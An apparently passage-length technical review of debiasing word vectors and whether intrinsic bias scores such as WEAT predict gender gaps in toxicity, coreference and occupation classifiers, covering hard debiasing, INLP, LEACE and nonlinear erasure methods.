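Gender stereotypes about jobs may be the wrong bias to remove from an abuse filter's word vectors. Sweeney and Najafian instead tried to remove the link between identity terms and negative sentiment. Nakeshimana presents their work in an MIT lecture, *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning for NLP*.

Their measure trains a simple classifier on the vectors to tell positive words from negative ones. The classifier then estimates the probability of negative sentiment for each identity term, such as "American", "Mexican" and "German". If the vectors were fair in this respect, all the terms would have equal shares of the negative sentiment, so the bias score is the distance between the actual shares and equal ones. To reduce the bias, they use adversarial training to move each identity term to a neutral point between positive and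 negative words, while trying to keep the rest of its meaning.

They then used the vectors in a convolutional network for toxicity and calculated the AUC for each identity term on template sentences, over several training runs. According to Nakeshimana, the ordinary vectors led to large differences between groups, and the debiased ones gave better results. The lecture has no figures for the improvement, and its examples concern national origin instead of gender. The approach is promising mainly because its target, the sentiment of identity terms, is closer to the task. Elsafoury and colleagues found that words for women lie closer to swear words than words for men do in most sets of static vectors. Moving identity terms towards neutral sentiment would probably reduce that difference.

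### Why the results differ

The training data seem to explain most of the bias in these experiments. Park and colleagues found almost the same gap with random vectors as with word2vec in one network. The gap was far smaller after gender swapping, and there was hardly any gap with a different set of tweets. In the sexist tweets, the labels link women with sexism, and debiasing the vectors does not change the labels.

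The studies also differ in whether training can change the vectors. Park and colleagues used the debiased vectors as starting values, so training on the tweets could have restored some of the gender associations. This is a plausible reason for their poor results but probably not the main one, because Sun and colleagues froze their vectors and found no reliable improvement either. It would be easy to test this directly by training the same classifier on the same tweets, first with the debiased vectors frozen and then with them adjustable, but none of these studies did so.

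The studies also measure different things. The F1 scores that Şahinuç and colleagues report could stay the same even if errors shifted from men to women. Template sentences isolate the effect of a single word, but a classifier trained on sexism data does poorly on them, and differences between groups are hard to interpret when it can barely tell offensive sentences from harmless ones. Real posts avoid that problem, but posts about women and men differ in much more than gendered words. Sun and colleagues chose real posts because they think synthetic sentences fail to capture bias in real-world settings, but this gave them a sample with about seven times as many items about women as about men.

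GN-GloVe probably would not do better on the template tests. Hard debiasing probably helped in combination with gender swapping because of its equalizing step, which GN-GloVe lacks. GN-GloVe leaves "woman" and "man" distinct with or without the gender coordinate.

GN-GloVe is more likely to help with harmless comments that contain a stereotyped word but no gendered one, such as "The nurse was late again". The template tests by Park and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues cannot detect this benefit because all their sentences contain a gendered term. A suitable test would fill templates with stereotypically female and male occupations. It would then compare GN-GloVe, with and without its gender coordinate, against the plain GloVe vectors that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same text.

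## Occupation classifiers, where debiasing can increase bias

Hard-debiased vectors widened the gap in false positives between women and men in Park and colleagues' abuse classifiers. The best explanation for such a result comes from research on classifiers that predict people's occupations from short biographies.

### The Bias in Bios task

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web for *Bias in Bios*, covering 28 occupations. Each biography opens by naming the person's occupation, as in the made-up example "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the text, which in this example mentions a degree and experience in patient support. The task is a simple stand-in for recruitment software that searches for candidates online. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns, so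 the data include only women and men.

They measure bias with the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it correctly. For occupation $y$, the gap between women and men is

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y=P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{woman},\,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{man},\,Y=y),$$

where $Y$ is the true occupation and $\hat Y$ the predicted one. The TPR is one minus the false negative rate, so the gap shows whose occupations the classifier misses more often.

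A classifier based on word counts recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those the classifier found, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession has. Surgeons fit a pattern across occupations, in which the recognition rate for women minus the rate for men correlated with the share of women at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the type of classifier.

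Scrubbing, De-Arteaga and colleagues' term for deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", reduced the gaps and hardly affected accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a neural network still predicted the person's gender correctly from the scrubbed text 68% of the time, using words such as "husband" and "women".

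Word vectors can also undo part of the scrubbing. A network trained on scrubbed biographies, which never contained "she", still gave the word a large weight when tested on the full text. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors, which allow a network to treat a word missing from its training data like similar words that were included.

The gap reflects both how women's and men's biographies are written and how the classifier responds to gendered words. Swapping the gendered words in a biography isolates the classifier's response, and the result can disagree with the gap. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) found that the two measures showed bias in opposite directions for a few occupations, including DJ and pastor.

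### Hard debiasing and strong debiasing

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a bidirectional attention network on these biographies. They used 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and kept them frozen during training.

They compared plain GloVe, scrubbed text, hard debiasing and a variant they call strong debiasing. Strong debiasing removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she", and then equalizes the gendered pairs, so the two words of a pair end up with the same vector. Wang and colleagues later used a similar variant for coreference.

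The table also shows the two steps of strong debiasing separately. The TPR gap is the absolute value of the gap, averaged over all occupations, and the TNR gap is the same measure for true negatives. For the last column, Prost and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the person's gender from the network's last internal layer.

| Input | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Gender predicted correctly |
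|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 0.0031 | 86% |
| Plain GloVe, scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 0.0024 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 0.0037 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 0.0023 | 66% |
| Gender direction removed only | 81.5% | 0.103 | 0.0032 | – |
| Pairs merged only | 81.7% | 0.080 | 0.0029 | – |

Hard debiasing increased the TPR gap by 31%. The paper's text gives 20%, which doesn't match its table. Strong debiasing reduced the gap by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy. Scrubbing reduced it just as much but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because deleting words breaks up the sentences. Prost and colleagues do not report the variation between training runs, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

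### Why pronouns became a clearer signal

Prost and colleagues suggest that hard debiasing removes noise that hid the gender of the pronouns. They measured each word's component along the gender direction in plain GloVe and averaged it over each biography. Men's biographies averaged −0.166 and women's −0.138, where lower means more male. The two distributions overlapped so much that a biography's average predicted the person's gender poorly.

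About 95% of the words in a biography are gender-neutral, so they largely determine this average. When Prost and colleagues averaged only the gendered words, the biographies of women and men separated clearly, on either side of zero.

In a made-up example, each 20-word biography contains 19 neutral words and one pronoun. "She" has a gender component of 0.4 and "he" has −0.4, so the pronoun raises or lowers the biography's average by 0.02. The neutral words average between −0.25 and −0.05, depending on the subject. A woman's biography can then average between about −0.22 and −0.03, and a man's between about −0.26 and −0.07. Because these ranges mostly overlap, an average of −0.15 gives almost no information about gender.

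Hard debiasing sets the gender component of all 19 neutral words to zero. Every woman's biography now scores 0.02 and every man's −0.02. The pronoun contributes no more than before, but the other words no longer obscure it, so the network can easily learn that surgeons tend to have negative scores.

This explanation is plausible, but two results in the table fit it poorly. First, the network's last layer already revealed gender 86% of the time with plain GloVe, and hard debiasing raised this by only two points. A network with attention can pick out a pronoun directly, so it may not have needed the cleaner average. Second, removing the gender direction from all words should close the channel altogether, yet making only this change still left the gap higher than with plain GloVe. Prost and colleagues suggest that the projection does not properly handle explicitly gendered words. That could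 explain why the gap did not shrink, but not why it grew. The increase of 0.012 may be chance, in which case the increase of 0.028 with hard debiasing is less certain too.

The same process might have contributed to Park and colleagues' result by making the link between words for women and the "sexist" label easier to learn.

### What this implies for GN-GloVe

No one seems to have tested GN-GloVe on the biographies, so the following is an inference. The full GN-GloVe vector encodes gender even more explicitly than hard-debiased GloVe does, because training pushes "he" and "she" towards opposite ends of one coordinate.

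Hard debiasing removes the gender component of neutral words, whereas GN-GloVe lets them keep a value in the gender coordinate. These values would add some noise to the pronoun signal, but they also reflect stereotypes that a classifier could use. Neither effect gives much reason to expect a smaller gap.

Dropping the gender coordinate leaves pairs such as "he" and "she" with different neutral parts. It resembles the experiment in which Prost and colleagues only removed the gender direction, which did not shrink the gap. Merging the pairs worked better, so a sensible next step would be to drop the coordinate and then give both words in each pair the average of their neutral parts. This needs no retraining, and the *gn_glove* word lists already contain the pairs.

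### Iterative nullspace projection

Strong debiasing still left enough information to predict gender 66% of the time, when always guessing "man" would be right about 54% of the time. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, tried to remove more with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions to remove from data. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction $w$.
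2. Remove that direction from every vector: $x\leftarrow x-\dfrac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors. It has to find a different direction, at right angles to the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

The second step is the neutralizing step of hard debiasing, except that it uses a learned direction instead of $g$ and does not exempt gendered words. At the end, gender is "linearly guarded", meaning that no linear classifier can predict it from the vectors better than a constant guess. This holds for the data used to find the directions, but only approximately for new data.

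Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their method to GloVe vectors, apparently the plain ones that Zhao and colleagues released with GN-GloVe. They used the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy in separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing the differences within ten chosen pairs, such as "she" and "he", left it at 80.7%. Gender is therefore spread over many directions that people would not think to list.

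The method also did well on most of the tests that Gonen and Goldberg had applied to GN-GloVe. Clusters no longer matched the original bias, the WEAT associations between first names and stereotypes were no longer significant, and their curved-boundary classifier predicted gender no better than chance. But an occupation's original bias still correlated at 0.734 with that of its neighbours, compared with 0.852 before, and a small neural network recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

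Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography as a single vector, using word counts, the sum of its fastText vectors or the output of BERT rather than GloVe. They erased gender from this vector before a linear classifier predicted the occupation. The gaps below are root mean squares over the occupations, which give large gaps more weight, so they are not comparable with Prost and colleagues' averages.

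| Biography vector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| fastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With fastText and BERT, the gap roughly halved and accuracy fell by more than five points. INLP took 150 rounds for fastText and 300 for BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Some of the directions it deleted must have helped to identify occupations.

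### LEACE

Most of those rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection keeps linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes the rest of the vectors less. The projection removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves why this works. It defines gender as linearly guarded when a linear classifier predicting gender cannot use the vectors to lower its expected loss. This is the loss that training minimizes, not accuracy, and the proof covers all convex losses, including the usual ones. Gender is guarded in this sense exactly when the average vector is the same for women and men. If the averages are equal, any weighted sum of the coordinates also has the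 same average in both groups, and a linear classifier cannot lower its expected loss by using it. For two groups, removing one direction is therefore enough.

Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the groups, and reverses the rescaling. For two groups, the result is

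$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta ,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\delta$ the difference between the two group averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together (assumed here to be invertible).

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, each with an average of zero, and women and men differ on average only in the first. The first coordinate has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. An ordinary projection would set the first coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess from the second coordinate, which is half the second coordinate's value, so (3, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 1). The guess has the same average for women and men because the second coordinate does. LEACE's average squared change to the vectors is 1.75, compared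 with 2 for the projection.

On BERT vectors of the biographies, LEACE reduced the root-mean-square gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. These figures seem to come from a classifier trained before the erasure. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. A new classifier trained on erased vectors should come closer to the second result, a reduction in the gap of about 20%.

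### Equal averages and unequal error rates

Linear erasure makes average scores equal over all women and all men, but the TPR gap compares women and men within one occupation. About 9% of the women and 1% of the men in the biographies are nurses. (These figures come from counts in Prost and colleagues' paper, where the female and male headings are swapped.) A hypothetical "nurse" score that averages 1 for nurses of either gender and 0 for everyone else would average 0.09 over all women and 0.01 over all men. If erasure removes this difference by lowering every woman's score by 0.08, female nurses will average 0.92 and male nurses 1, creating a gap. Real classifiers start out favouring female nurses, so the shift may help, but nothing ensures that it is the right size.

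He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable for a task with two labels. If the label is associated with the attribute, a linear score that separates the labels cannot have the same average for every value of the attribute both overall and within each label. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages within each label but leaves the overall difference. They tested it for privacy on face photographs and chest X-rays, so its effect on the gap in biographies is unknown.

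Ravfogel and colleagues had a similar idea in 2020 and, for the biographies, trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. This may partly explain why INLP halved the gap while LEACE with a refitted classifier did not, though INLP also removed far more directions.

A 2025 method erases the attribute while preserving the relation between the vectors and the task label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that it tends to preserve average and worst-group accuracy better on the biographies when occupation and gender are strongly correlated. He et al. point out that such a method gives the same predictions as LEACE if the linear classifier is then trained without a penalty on large weights, so the advantage depends on how the classifier is trained.

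### Non-linear classifiers

A classifier that can combine coordinates can still detect gender when the group averages are equal. Suppose women's vectors are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier trained with a standard loss learns to give everyone the same score. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn that rule. The networks used for toxicity detection are non-linear and take a sequence of word vectors as input instead of one vector for the whole text, so linear erasure does not guarantee that they cannot detect gender.

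Newer methods are designed to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for women and men. LEOPARD, introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), first applies a version of LEACE and then searches for a projection that makes the two distributions as similar as possible. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. On GloVe vectors, LEOPARD reduced a neural network's accuracy in telling male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 51.8%, while the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

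Erasure harmed occupation classification much more when the biographies were represented as BERT vectors. FaRM and KRaM in the table are two earlier non-linear methods. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 79.5% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |
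| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | – | 72.7% | 0.104 |

With 50 dimensions, gender was almost unrecoverable, yet half of the gap remained, and KRaM had a smaller gap although it hid gender less well. Some of the remaining gap is probably sampling noise. The data include only 136 female rappers, about 34 in a test set of this size, so their measured TPR can easily be off by eight points. Consistent with noise, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.84 to almost zero. Part of the improvement may also come from worse classification, because a classifier that recognizes far fewer people in every occupation has less room for a gap.

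Two methods from 2026 remove gender with less loss of occupation accuracy. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove gender gradually and check what non-linear classifiers can still recover. After the best earlier method they tested, classifiers still predicted gender from the biographies with accuracy 8 points above chance using ordinary BERT vectors, and 14 points above using BERT vectors adapted to the task. Their method brought gender accuracy close to chance, and lost little occupation accuracy when it used vectors from the larger DeepSeek model and had the occupation labels. They conclude that the trade-off may depend more on what a particular model has learned than on the real link between gender and occupation.

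In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to produce a vector that is independent of gender, and a second to rebuild the original from that vector and the person's gender. When gender could be predicted from the erased BERT vectors with about 56% accuracy, occupation could be predicted with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56 to 61% for Akbari and colleagues' method. Simai and colleagues' proof that only gender information is lost assumes that all other information in the vector is independent of gender, but a person's occupation is not independent of gender. They warn, partly for this reason, that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

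## Whether bias scores for vectors predict bias in classifiers

Most research on debiasing word vectors assumes that vectors with lower bias scores lead to fairer systems. In the toxicity and hate-speech experiments described earlier, lower bias scores seldom coincided with smaller error gaps, but each study compared fewer than ten sets of vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the assumption on hundreds of trained models.

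Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that word vectors reproduce associations found in people. Other researchers later used it to predict whether a system would be biased, a different purpose that needs its own evidence. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers that used WEAT or its version for sentences at the main conferences on language technology and fairness since January 2020.

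### Making vectors more and less biased

To look for a correlation, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many sets of vectors with different WEAT scores. They produced these by using two methods to raise and lower the scores.

Dataset balancing changes the text before training. To reduce bias, it deletes some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To increase bias, it deletes sentences that go against one, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". The researchers removed less than 5% of the text.

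Attract-Repel adjusts word vectors after training, moving some pairs of words closer together and others further apart while trying to preserve the rest of their meaning. To reduce bias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and to increase bias it does the reverse. Both methods used word lists from the three WEAT gender tests (career and family, maths and arts, science and arts), which the researchers expanded to between 200 and 400 words by adding each word's nearest neighbours.

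They did this with word2vec and fastText vectors, then froze the vectors and used them in the coreference system from the WinoBias experiments, in English only, and in Kim's network, which they trained to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They labelled the English test tweets by hand as aimed at men, women or neither. For Spanish, they had to rewrite the WEAT word lists because nearly all the nouns for science and the arts in the existing translation were grammatically feminine.

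For each system, they measured the gap between groups in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags) and in precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful). The paper calls equal precision "predictive parity", but the formula for it in the appendix describes equal false positive rates, which can hold even when precision differs. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they are about. If 500 of 1,000 tweets about one group are hateful, it flags 400 correctly and 50 by mistake, so its precision is 89%. If only 100 of 1,000 tweets about another group are hateful, it flags 80 correctly and 90 by mistake, so its precision is 47%. The appendix then describes the gap as a difference in precision, so the results presumably concern precision.

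### No consistent relation

The table shows the correlations between WEAT and the gender gaps:

| Task and vectors | Precision gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, word2vec | Moderate, positive | Moderate, positive |
| English coreference, fastText | None | None |
| English hate speech, both | None | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, word2vec | None | None |
| Spanish hate speech, fastText | Moderate, negative | None |

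For English hate speech, WEAT had no overall correlation with the recall gap, but it did when the vectors were separated by debiasing method. The correlation was moderately positive for vectors changed with Attract-Repel and negative for those changed by dataset balancing. Both trends appeared with word2vec and fastText and were stronger with fastText. The vectors therefore seemed to affect the classifier, but the same change in WEAT could accompany opposite changes in the recall gap, depending on the method.

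Despite the positive correlation, a developer who used Attract-Repel to lower WEAT would probably have made this classifier less equal. The gap is recall for tweets about men minus recall for tweets about women, and it was already about −6 points with unmodified vectors. If it falls along with WEAT, the difference between the groups grows.

Precision varied more, and the variation depended on the type of vector. The classifier's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women with unmodified fastText vectors, but 4 points lower with unmodified word2vec vectors.

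The Spanish results are weaker evidence because they rest on fewer sets of vectors and only one WEAT test for each kind of bias. The classifier detected hate speech against women better than other hate speech, with F1 scores in the high 80s, and changing the vectors did not alter this consistently. For hate speech against migrants, F1 scores were in the low 60s. One positive correlation appeared for migrants, in recall, when fastText was used with dataset balancing, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think it is probably noise.

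They conclude that researchers should measure progress in debiasing by testing the finished system rather than by using WEAT. Their results support this advice well for hate speech, but WEAT was of some use for coreference with word2vec.

### Why the experiment left out GN-GloVe

The experiment used no GloVe vectors and tested neither GN-GloVe nor hard debiasing. In a footnote, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say they would expect these two methods to improve WEAT scores without changing the bias of the finished system, because Gonen and Goldberg had found that the methods leave a word's neighbours in place. They chose dataset balancing and Attract-Repel because both move many words relative to one another, which they checked by plotting the vectors.

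They expected this but did not test it, and other results fit it poorly. In Wang and colleagues' tests with first names, GN-GloVe did not improve the WEAT score for career and family, yet it cut the gap in coreference by more than half. Hard debiasing mostly widened the error gaps in Park and colleagues' abuse classifiers. So downstream bias can change even when the clusters remain or the WEAT score stays the same.

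### Matching the words in both tests

The scores in these experiments also measure different stereotypes. One WEAT test measures whether maths words are closer to male words than arts words are, while WinoBias tests whether a system assumes that physicians are men and secretaries are women. There is even less reason to expect the maths test to predict how well a classifier detects insults to women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) therefore repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the test data.

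For coreference, they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually frequent in hateful tweets. They scored each word $w$ by

$$\log_2\frac{P(w\mid\text{hateful})}{P(w)},$$

which is 1 if the word is twice as frequent in hateful tweets as in all tweets. From the 40 highest-scoring words they picked eight by hand, including "evil", "idiot" and "stupid". They chose eight characteristic words of harmless tweets in the same way, and pairs such as "king" and "queen" for the two genders. A high WEAT score then means that male words are closer than female words to hateful ones.

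They made 45 versions of each set of vectors by applying the same two methods as before at different strengths. The table gives the rank correlations between WEAT scores and the gender gaps. The last column gives the range over the three original WEAT tests and both types of vector.

| Gap | Matched words, word2vec | Matched words, fastText | Original WEAT words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference Type 1, F1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
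| Coreference Type 2, F1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.09 |
| Hate speech, precision | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech, recall | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.15 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, F1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.03 |

Matching the words turned almost no correlation into a very strong one in coreference, but made little difference in hate-speech detection. Of the six hate-speech correlations with matched words, only the 0.33 was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ranks. Katô and Miyao also compared tweets in African-American English with tweets in white-sounding English, using matched words for race. The correlations were between −0.23 and 0.24, and none was significant.

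The signs of the gender correlations are as expected. If male words lie close to hateful ones, a classifier should flag more tweets about men. Catching more hateful tweets would raise recall for men, while flagging more harmless ones would lower precision. F1 combines precision and recall, so the two effects partly cancel out. There may be a real relation here, but one too weak to guide the choice of vectors for a filter.

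The strong result for coreference also calls for caution, because Katô and Miyao used expanded versions of the matched lists both to modify the vectors and to measure them. Attract-Repel moved "physician" relative to "he", WEAT measured the distance between the two words, and WinoBias tested whether the system linked them. With the original lists, they modified the vectors mainly along other stereotypes, so there was little reason to expect WinoBias scores to change. The comparison shows that the positions of job words' vectors affect coreference, but not that WEAT could be used to rank GN-GloVe against hard debiasing, since neither method works by moving selected pairs.

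A good WEAT score did not guarantee fairness either. Even when the matched WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1 score was about ten points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the WinoBias test with WEAT.

They suggest that the two tasks differ because coreference links one word to another, much as WEAT compares one word with another. Hate-speech detection has to classify a whole tweet, which may be harmless even if it contains a hateful word. They say they could not confirm this explanation.

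GN-GloVe might well do better than plain GloVe on a matched test, because "idiot" and "stupid" have no gender in their meaning and its penalty should apply to them as it does to "nurse". Judging by Katô and Miyao's results, though, a better score of this kind would be of little use in predicting whether a hate-speech filter makes equal errors.

### Word lists, frequency and geometry

WEAT can also be a poor measure of the vectors themselves. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that researchers have not agreed on what evidence a bias measure needs to be trusted.

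*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that the choice of attribute words can reverse the result of a bias test. Compared with "curtain", "door" is rated more male when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". The effect size is 2, the largest possible, in both cases.

With one word in each target set, it could not be anything else. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the association scores of the two words, their standard deviation is half the distance between them, so

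$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm2,$$

however small the difference is. The example exaggerates the problem for real tests, which have eight or more words in each set and reach an effect size near 2 only if nearly all the words agree. But a real test can also give two sets of vectors the same effect size when the underlying differences in cosine are much larger in one than in the other, and a classifier may respond to that.

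Researchers also tend to borrow word lists from one another. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected lists from earlier work and found that researchers often reuse them in contexts they weren't designed for. They also found that the words have social biases and linguistic features of their own, which can affect the scores.

Word frequency causes another problem. Suppose a neutral word $w$ has the same dot product with "he" as with "she", so that it favours neither. WEAT uses cosines, and their difference is

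$$\cos(w,\text{he})-\cos(w,\text{she})=\frac{w\cdot\text{he}}{\|w\|}\left(\frac{1}{\|\text{he}\|}-\frac{1}{\|\text{she}\|}\right).$$

This is zero only if the two pronouns' vectors have equal length or the dot product is zero. A vector's length depends on how often its word occurs, so WEAT can find a bias in a word that has none. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought this would rarely matter for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most texts. But "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times in the Wikipedia text that Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) used for *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*.

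Valentini and colleagues measured how word frequency affects bias scores by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia and training vectors on the result. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, so no word should score as male or female. They did this five times and averaged the scores. With both GloVe and word2vec, frequent words still scored as male, and the bias was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words scored as female with GloVe. A simpler score, which compares how often a word occurs near male and near female words, did not clearly depend on frequency.

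This is convincing evidence that part of the measured gender bias is an artefact. The artefact affects the scores of single words most. WEAT compares two sets of target words, so an effect common to both cancels out. The artefact therefore matters for WEAT only if the sets differ, for example if the maths words are rarer than the arts words.

The shape of the vector space can distort WEAT too. In many sets of word vectors, most vectors point in roughly the same direction, which raises all the cosines and can hide or exaggerate differences between them. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) corrected for this by rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, as LEACE does in its first step. They repeated ten WEAT tests on seven models, two of them static. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it.

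The static vectors changed less than this total suggests. Only one of the ten GloVe results changed, and it concerned race. The career stereotype stayed strong in both GloVe (1.72 before rescaling and 1.63 after) and word2vec (1.89 and 1.81). The maths and science stereotypes in word2vec were no longer significant. It is hard to say whether the word2vec scores before or after rescaling are right, because rescaling did not clearly improve those vectors' agreement with human ratings of word similarity, whereas it did for GloVe.

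These flaws make it risky to compare WEAT scores across vectors from different texts or methods. They probably explain less of the missing correlation in hate speech detection, where the researchers compared modified versions of the same vectors.

### What the classifier learns from the tweets

WEAT scores are based on cosine similarity, which gives every coordinate equal weight, whereas a classifier learns its own weights from the labelled tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues froze the vectors during training, but every classifier for a given language learned from the same tweets, so each could pick up any link in them between "woman" and hate speech. This would explain why vectors with quite different WEAT scores sometimes led to nearly the same recall gap.

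Chance errors can also hide a correlation. Katô and Miyao report that the English test set contains 1,837 tweets aimed at men and 1,594 aimed at women. Only the hateful tweets count towards recall. If a quarter of those aimed at women were hateful, classifying four of the hateful ones differently would change recall by about one percentage point. Katô and Miyao trained ten classifiers on each set of unmodified vectors to see how much the results varied, but apparently only one on each modified set.

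If a share $q$ of the variation in the measured gaps is real and the rest is chance, a true correlation $r$ will appear as about $r\sqrt q$. With $q=0.5$, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42. Chance could therefore make a moderate correlation look weak, but it is a poor explanation for the opposite trends that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found with their two methods, since both trends appeared with both types of vector.

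### People mentioned and people writing

Bias scores for vectors may also fail to predict author bias, which is the unequal treatment of posts by women and by men. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that how a model represents words about a group need not be related to how well it works for members of that group.

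Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, and a classifier that labels posts as positive, negative or neutral. Each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word, and no group uses its own name. Southerners, for example, complain about things that are "northern". The classifier learns that "northern" is negative, which looks like a bias against northerners. Removing this association makes the classifier worse at recognizing negative posts by southerners and no better for northerners, because they never use the word.

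Debiasing a group's name therefore helps the group's members as authors only if they use the name more often than other people do, or use it differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and give several counterexamples. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman. Changing the vectors of those names would affect the women's posts more than the stars' posts. The main exception is reclaimed slurs, which members of the group do use differently.

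Cabello and colleagues also compared three bias scores with two measures of fairness across 13 language models. The fairness measures show how much better a model predicts the words men choose in fill-in-the-blank sentences than those women choose. Some of the models with the highest bias scores were among the fairest. This comparison is less conclusive than the thought experiment because it covered only 13 models, the bias scores often disagreed with one another, and the paper reports the sign of each correlation but not its size.

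The argument fits Sun and colleagues' finding that scores for vectors did not predict author bias. As Cabello and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' results on hate speech, because those concern target bias, which involves the people a tweet is about. Many of the relevant tweets contain the word "woman", so its vector is part of the classifier's input, and a connection between bias in the vectors and bias in the classifier would be more plausible.

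### Newer work on language models

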